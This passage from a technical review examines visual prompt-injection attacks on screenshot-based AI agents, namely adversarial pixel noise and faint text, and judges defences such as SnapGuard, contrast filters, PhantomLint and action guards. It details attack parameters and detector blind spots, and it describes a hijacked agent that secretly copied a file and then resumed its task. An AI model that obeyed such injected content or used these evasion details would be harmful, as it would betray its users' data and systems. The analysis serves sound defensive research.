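| The user's request | A rough idea | The request or a paraphrase of it, in the tests |
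| The display | Text that stays legible after resizing | The monitor's size and colour profile |
| Control of the page | A small area | The whole visible page |

In return, WebInject gives an attacker who has the agent's model much tighter control over the agent. The attacker can dictate the exact coordinates of a click, and success doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction. Training a model not to follow commands on web pages may therefore offer little protection, though Wang and colleagues didn't test models with such training.

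### Can people see the noise?

Wang and colleagues call the changes imperceptible to humans but didn't test this on people. They rely on the 16-level limit, which earlier work on adversarial images generally treats as hard to notice, and they print some examples of altered pages.

The limit may be less suitable for web pages than for photographs, whose texture helps to hide noise. Much of a web page is plain white, and a pixel 16 levels below white has a luminance contrast of 14%. The eye averages out much of any fine noise, but changes on white can't cancel completely because white pixels can only get darker. If the search pushed half the pixels up by 16 levels and half down, only the downward changes would take effect, and the area would emit about 7% less light. People could easily overlook a uniform loss of 7%, but they might notice grain or blotches on a blank page.

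Dai and colleagues write that WebInject's full-screen noise is "easy to detect by the user". They support this with a small test in which 30 people each looked at ten pairs of screenshots, one showing MIRAGE and the other a competing attack, and chose which looked malicious. In the pairs with the rebuilt WebInject, they chose WebInject 55 times and MIRAGE five times.

That is good evidence that the rebuilt noise was more conspicuous than MIRAGE in those pictures, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary user would notice WebInject. The participants knew that something was wrong and had a second picture for comparison, so the test didn't measure whether people would notice the noise unprompted or how strong it must be before they can see it. No pair included an unaltered page. The 60 votes came from only two pairs of screenshots per competing attack. The paper also doesn't give the pixel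 limit of the rebuilt version, and the noise would be easier to see at 32 levels than at 16.

The paper also misreports its total. The text says participants picked MIRAGE as malicious only eight times in all the trials, but the table gives eight for the pop-up comparison alone and 22 of 300 overall.

Dai and colleagues also use LPIPS, an automatic measure that estimates with a neural network how different two images look. Higher scores mean a larger difference from the original. The rebuilt WebInject scored 0.275 and MIRAGE 0.068. An attack with an obvious pop-up scored only 0.093, although people picked it as malicious in 52 of 60 comparisons. LPIPS is therefore a poor guide to whether a user would suspect a page, perhaps because it gives a higher score to slight noise across the whole image than to a glaring change in one place.

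MIRAGE owes part of its advantage to assuming that the attacker can't touch the page itself and controls only a picture about 300 pixels square, such as an advertisement. An image generator redraws the picture, guided by the target model's gradient, and MIRAGE then adjusts the darkest 30% of its pixels by up to 16 levels. A viewer who hasn't seen the original has little reason to suspect the new picture. The researchers concede that it can look odd on a plain, light background, and they recommend dark, busy images to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

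MIRAGE also worked better than the rebuilt WebInject against SeeAct, a research agent that doesn't rely on screenshots alone. SeeAct first describes its next action from the screenshot, then uses the page's code to find the matching button. MIRAGE hijacked both stages in 70% to 97% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 75% for the rebuilt WebInject. The rebuilt version's rates are far below the roughly 97% that Wang and colleagues reported for the original. The agents, tasks and scoring all differed, and a rebuilt attack may lack details that made the original work, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods would rank if each team ran its own.

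### From the model's output to real damage

Wang and colleagues scored the action the model wrote in response to a single screenshot and didn't measure whether any harm followed. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed attacks through to their effects on a computer and found that a large share failed along the way.

The attacker in this study wants an agent to run a harmful command, such as one that copies a private key, changes a configuration file or stops a service. The attack uses a 700 × 500 pixel picture on a web page. The researchers optimised the picture on the same model they attacked, and changed each pixel value in the starting image by up to 32 levels. The picture is meant to pass for ordinary web content, but the researchers don't claim the changes are invisible to people.

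They combined 15 harmful goals with two websites under their control and four harmless tasks, which makes 120 cases for each of five models and 600 in total. All the damage took place on isolated virtual machines. They measured success at three points:

- The model's output contained the whole target command: 507 cases (84.5%).
- The agent's software recognised the output as the target action, which meant opening a terminal and entering the command: 282 cases (47.0%).
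- A check of the machine afterwards found the intended damage, such as a copied file or a stopped service: 122 cases (20.3%).

| Model | Command in output | Recognised as the action | Damage done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |

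UI-TARS produced the command every time but never did any damage. It often clicked in the wrong place or repeated actions. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successful attacks, so the overall success rate of 20.3% depends heavily on which models the researchers tested.

Liu and colleagues report the first measure for the 600 online cases, but elsewhere describe it as a result from stored screenshots, before the picture went onto a live page. If the stored-screenshot description is right, part of the fall from 84.5% to 47.0% occurred because the live screenshots differed slightly from the stored ones and the model no longer produced the command.

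A separate check showed that small differences can matter that much. The picture produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts at the position it was trained for, but in none of 96 attempts across eight other positions. Random pictures didn't reliably produce the command. Position matters because an attacker who posts a picture on someone else's site often can't control exactly where it appears. A faint sentence would stay readable if it moved across the page.

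One can't apply the same losses to WebInject's success rates, because Wang and colleagues already required a correctly formatted action and a click takes only one step. Liu and colleagues' agents had to open a terminal and then type a command. But a click at the right coordinates only starts an attack. The page must then respond as the attacker intends, and the agent may go back or close the window in its next step.

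When an attack did succeed, it could be hard to spot. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file for the attacker, and then went back to the software installation it had been asked to do. A user who checked only whether the installation had worked would have found nothing wrong.

All four harmless tasks in the main experiment also required the agent to open a terminal, so running the harmful command was only a small departure from its task. It would be a much larger departure for an agent booking a flight, and the rate of damage might be lower.

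## Contrast filters and other checks on the screenshot

Faint text and optimised pixel changes both reach the agent through the screenshot, so a program could inspect or alter each screenshot before the model receives it. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that inspects screenshots and blocks suspicious ones before the agent acts. The program receives only the image, without the page's code or the user's request, and leaves the agent's model unchanged, so an operator could add it to an existing screenshot-only agent.

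### How SnapGuard examines a screenshot

SnapGuard combines two checks. The first measures how unevenly brightness changes across the page. The software converts the screenshot to grey and calculates a gradient at each pixel, which is how steeply the brightness changes there. If g is the size of the gradient, the visual stability indicator is the variance of g over the whole image:

indicator = average of g² − (average of g)²

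A page with print, photographs and blank areas has many steep gradients and many near-zero ones, so it scores high. A nearly uniform page scores low. In the researchers' data, pages with injections tended to be smoother than others, so they treat any score below 4,450 as suspicious, a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless images. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

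This signal barely responds to faint text. Suppose the software uses the Sobel filter, a common choice that multiplies the brightness step at a straight edge by four. Text that differs from its background by 12 brightness levels then produces gradients of about 48. If those edges cover 2% of the page, they add about 46 to the average of g², which is 1% of the threshold. An attacker could therefore add faint words to a busy shopping page and hardly change its score, while a harmless form with a lot of white space might score low. The malicious images may also have been smoother because they came from simpler pages. Measuring the same pages with and without the injection would show how much the injection contributes.

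The second check reads the words. SnapGuard runs Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, on the screenshot and on a copy in which it reverses near-white pixels:

new value = 255 − old value, if the pixel's grey value is above 240

All other pixels stay the same. SnapGuard then searches the text from both versions for prompts to click something, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override instructions.

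The reversal has very different effects on either side of its threshold:

| Text on background | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|
| 250 on white | 5 levels | 5 levels |
| 243 on white | 12 levels | 12 levels |
| 241 on white | 14 levels | 14 levels |
| 240 on white | 15 levels | 240 levels |
| Black on white | 255 levels | 0 levels |
| 140 on mid-grey 128 | 12 levels | 12 levels |

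The filter turns text that is 15 levels darker than a white background into nearly white text on black. At 14 levels, it inverts both the text and the background, so the contrast between them doesn't increase. Black text on white disappears, so SnapGuard also has to read the original screenshot.

The reversal might still help with the faintest text. OCR programs usually separate letters from the page by brightness, and on a page full of black print they may group pale letters with the white background. Removing the black print could prevent that, although the grey edges of the letters would remain. The reversal does nothing for most coloured text. In the standard web colours, light blue has a grey value of about 205 and yellow about 226, both below the threshold, so text like Brave's would probably not change.

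### Accuracy, false alarms and cost

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious images from eight types of attack and 948 harmless ones, following the WAInjectBench benchmark. They compared it with several other detectors, including GPT-4o prompted to find attacks.

| Images | Flagged by SnapGuard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Visible injections, browser tasks | 82% | 89% |
| Visible injections, computer tasks | 81% | 93% |
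| Injected page elements | 80% | 80% |
| Altered product images | 75% | 4% |
| Instructions in user posts | 71% | 92% |
| Pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| WebInject | 53% | 0% |
| Altered images within screenshots | 13% | 0% |
| Harmless images containing text | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

On average, SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks and GPT-4o caught 55%. SnapGuard's advantage comes from attacks that contain few or no readable instructions. WebInject's noise contains no words, so either the stability indicator or ordinary words on the page must have triggered SnapGuard's alarms for WebInject attacks. When attacks altered images within screenshots, SnapGuard was no more likely to flag them than harmless screenshots.

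The results are broken down by attack and include no detection rate for text 5 or 12 levels from its background. Two findings suggest that the reversal recovers some concealed text, though neither comes with a contrast value. In one example, a government form looked harmless and OCR extracted only the form's own text, but the reversed copy revealed instructions to the agent. Removing the reversal also lowered the average detection rate from 66% to 57%.

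Another test suggests that most detections don't depend on very faint text. SnapGuard's accuracy held steady even when the researchers added strong random noise to the images. That noise should have hidden small letters whose pixel values were only a few levels from the background's.

The false alarms would be a problem in everyday use. An agent takes a new screenshot after every action, so if alarms were independent, a harmless ten-step task would have a 78% chance of triggering at least one. The real figure would be lower because successive screenshots of the same page look alike. If one screenshot in 1,000 contained an attack, SnapGuard would raise about 210 false alarms for every attack it caught.

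SnapGuard takes 1.81 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o. OCR accounts for nearly all of SnapGuard's time. Replacing Tesseract with GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL as the text reader barely improved accuracy and raised the time to about 16 seconds. With Tesseract, SnapGuard would still add about 18 seconds to a ten-step task.

### Strengthening faint text

SnapGuard's reversal is a limited way to make faint text easier to inspect. Stretching a narrow range of levels over the whole scale is more direct. If software maps levels 240 to 255 onto 0 to 255, every difference in that range grows 17-fold. White stays at 255, while text at level 250 moves to 170, which raises its on-screen luminance contrast from 4.4% to 60%. Text at 243 moves to 51, and its contrast rises from 10.4% to 97%.

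One stretched copy covers only near-white colours. Text at level 140 on a background at level 128 needs another copy, and covering the whole scale in ranges of 15 levels takes 17 copies. SnapGuard takes about 1.8 seconds to read two versions of an image, so at the same speed 17 versions would take about 15 seconds. Stretching also brings out harmless details, such as watermarks, shadows and striped table rows, which the OCR program may misread as letters.

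Zhang and colleagues include contrast enhancement in what they call visual input sanitisation, but its benefit depends on how the enhanced image is used. Several of the models they tested can already read text that differs from its background by one level. If the operator sends the enhanced copy only to the agent's model, the attacker's words become easier for the model to read. The copy is useful if a separate detector checks it, or if it helps the user see why the agent is behaving strangely.

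### Removing faint text

The opposite approach is to erase differences that a person would miss, so that the model receives roughly what the user sees. JPEG compression already erases some faint text as a side effect. The simplest deliberate method is to round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 17, only 16 values remain: 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255.

When levels are rounded to the nearest multiple of 17, white stays at 255 and level 250 becomes 255, so text 5 levels below white vanishes. Level 243 becomes 238, so text 12 levels below white ends up 17 levels below it. Levels 128 and 140 also differ by 12, but both become 136, so text in one on a background of the other vanishes. The table compares steps of 17 and 51 for these colours and for ordinary interface text.

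| Text on background | Luminance contrast | Original difference | Step of 17 | Step of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 on white | 4.4% | 5 levels | gone | gone |
| 243 on white | 10.4% | 12 levels | 17 levels | gone |
| 140 on 128 | 21% | 12 levels | gone | gone |
| 127 on 128 | 1.7% | 1 level | 17 levels | 51 levels |
| Very pale disabled button, 213 on 229 | 15% | 16 levels | gone | gone |
| Disabled button, 184 on 224 | 36% | 40 levels | 34 levels | gone |
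| Hint in a text box, 158 on white | 66% | 97 levels | 102 levels | 102 levels |

A step of 17 erases the very pale button label but strengthens the text at level 243, which had lower contrast than the label. A step of 51 removes all the faint near-white text but also erases a disabled button's label that a user could read easily. An agent that can't see the label may not realise that the button exists or that it has to fill in a form before the button will work.

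Rounding can also help an attacker. With a step of 51, level 127 rounds to 102 and level 128 rounds to 153, so a one-level difference that hardly anyone could see becomes a difference of 51 levels. Randomly shifting the rounding boundary would make this harder to exploit, but the agent would then see the same page differently from one capture to the next.

A better filter would account for letter size and background brightness, as models of human contrast sensitivity do. Most participants in the questionnaire by Li and colleagues could see the faint text once they knew about it, so even this filter would probably leave that text in place if it removed only what people can't detect. To remove everything that people overlook, it would have to erase text that most of them can see when they look for it.

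### Agents on pages with pale text

A filter that weakens pale text also makes ordinary pages harder to read, so how much it harms an agent's performance depends on how well the agent copes with low contrast. *RealGUINoise* comes close to measuring this, since one of its 39 alterations to web pages gives the text a low-contrast colour. But its average for visual alterations also includes cookie banners, small fonts, autoplaying videos and other changes. Even a separate figure for low contrast would be rough, because each alteration has only four or five tasks if the benchmark's 172 web tasks are divided evenly.

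Visual alterations reduced the number of completed tasks by an average of 16% across seven agents, less than delays, misleading content or changes in how the page responds did. Completed tasks fell by 6.6% for Claude Computer Use (running on Claude Opus 4.8) and 10.1% for Self-Operating Computer (running on GPT-5.5), the two web agents that work from the screen alone. They fell by 20.0% for WebVoyager and 41.4% for Browser-Use, which also receive information from the page's code, but the agents differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the code. A fifth web agent, OpenManus, received no screenshots and completed 6.2% fewer tasks. The two phone agents faced a different set of alterations that didn't include pale text.

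Blurring a page and removing its colour had almost no effect on task completion. This suggests a mild filter might do little harm, provided the letters stay legible. However, the researchers counted a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeded, so the completion rate may leave out failures that the filter caused.

The agents' steps changed more than their results. Under visual alterations, an agent's run differed from its run on the clean page by an average of 1.15 added, removed or replaced steps for every step in the clean run, the highest figure of the four categories of alteration. Agents also vary between runs on an unchanged page, so the alterations may not have caused all of this difference. Still, an operator who tests a contrast filter should check the agent's steps as well as whether it finishes.

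### Comparing the image with the page's text

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) also checks PDF files and web pages for words that they contain but a person can't see. The tool looks for blocks of text that resemble known injections. For each block, it renders the part of the page where the text should appear and runs Tesseract, an OCR program, on the image. It treats suspicious words as hidden if they are in the document's text but missing from the OCR result.

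This method works only if the OCR program reads no more text than a person can. Murray found that Tesseract could read text at level 254 on white, one level from its background, so the tool would have classed such text as visible. He therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. SnapGuard also uses Tesseract, but needs it to read text that the user can't.

Blurring resembles human vision more closely than rounding does, because it weakens small letters more than large ones. For example, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels. After this blur, a one-pixel stroke that was 12 levels below white is only about 2 levels below it, while the middle of an eight-pixel stroke of the same original shade is still about 11 levels below.

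PhantomLint found hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them and raised no alarm on six documents whose instructions were visible. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers (0.09%), a far lower rate than SnapGuard's, though the two were tested on very different material. PhantomLint examines only text that resembles a short list of phrases, mostly about reviews and job applications, so it might miss a false claim that an app is locked, like those Li and colleagues used. It also took an average of 68 seconds per paper, which may be acceptable for checking a submission but is far too slow for an agent that takes a screenshot every few seconds.

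Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, describe a much faster check that skips OCR. It runs in the browser in well under a millisecond and blocks text with an opacity below 10%, a font size near zero or a position off the screen. It doesn't compare the colours of text and background, although they say it could be extended to do so. The check would block black text at 2% opacity on white but allow fully opaque text at grey level 250, though both produce identical pixels in the screenshot.

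The check also missed most of the concealed text in its own evaluation. About 240 of the 1,000 test samples used page styling to hide instructions, and the check blocked 89 samples in total. Even if all 89 were styling attacks, it caught only about 37% of the attacks of that type.

Neither tool would have caught the instructions in Brave's attack on Comet. The words were part of an image, so the page's code contained no text to compare. Lan and Kaul acknowledge that instructions inside images bypass their check. A tool could instead look for words in the screenshot that are missing from the code, but logos, advertisements and photographs of signs would trigger false alarms. Flagging only phrases that resemble instructions would reduce those alarms, but would again miss unusually worded instructions.

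A screenshot-only agent would also need access to the page's code or the accessibility tree. Tests by Li and colleagues showed that attackers can manipulate these too. The risk is smaller if a separate program uses the code only for comparison and passes none of the text to the agent. If that program uses a language model, the model could still follow an instruction in the text it checks.

### Limits on what the agent may do

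Even a perfect filter for faint text would not stop attacks that use plainly visible text. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed misleading text in ordinary comments, messages and profiles, then tested five models on 1,111 altered phone screenshots. Their paper is also called *MIRAGE* but is unrelated to the attack by Dai and colleagues. The models chose the attacker's action in 23% to 30% of cases, and how realistic the text looked was almost unrelated to whether it worked. The researchers had rejected wording that read like an explicit command, so a search for command phrases, like the one in SnapGuard, might also miss much of this text.

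Limits on the agent's actions apply no matter how the attacker delivered the instruction. After Lan and Kaul's system checks for hidden text, a language model looks for signs of manipulation. A guard written in ordinary code then examines each request before the agent sends it. The guard allows requests only to approved sites. If the user asked only for information, it also blocks requests that would change or delete anything.

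The first two stages alone let 39.2% of attacks through. Adding the guard reduced this to 0.88%, or six attacks. These figures are based on the assumption that every attack would have succeeded without the defence, which overstates the danger to a model that sometimes ignores injections. The guard blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks because its rules were too rigid.

The guard's reliability depends on how accurately it interprets the user's request. Lan and Kaul tested 300 attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, and two succeeded. In both, politely worded instructions led the system to treat the task as needing permission to make changes, so the guard let the harmful action through. A safer design would set those permissions from the user's request before the agent opens any page.

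Such a guard is harder to build for a screenshot-only agent. The system that Lan and Kaul protect reads page code and proposes requests with a stated destination and type. A screenshot-only agent proposes a click at certain coordinates, which could open a menu, send a message or make a payment. To tell these apart, the guard could check the page's code for what is under the pointer, examine the screenshot again and risk the same deception, or wait until the app or browser tries to send something. Waiting is the most dependable option where the operator controls the network connection, but it can't prevent changes that stay on the device, such as deleting a file.

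Lan and Kaul propose asking the user to confirm ambiguous or high-stakes actions, though they didn't test this. Confirmation can work even if the user never sees the faint text, as long as the request accurately describes the action, including where the data will go or what will change. Ordinary code should write this description from the action itself, because the agent's model may repeat the attacker's false explanation.

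The number of requests matters too, because people who have to approve many harmless actions tend to stop reading the requests. If the agent asked the user about every SnapGuard alarm, it would ask 1.4 questions on average during a harmless ten-step task. It would interrupt less often if it asked only before spending money, sharing data or deleting something, but some attacks would still get through. In the tests by Li and colleagues, for example, the agent pressed a button with no obvious consequence, and only the app's publisher would know what the button did.

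### Resistance rates from developers

Developers also train models to resist injections, but published success rates may not apply to faint text. A model that ignores every clearly visible injection in a test might still follow a faint one if its training examples were all easy to see.

The data for the *BrowseSafe++* screenshot detector probably left out the faintest text. To cover such text, developers would have to test at several stated contrast levels and report transcriptions as well as actions.
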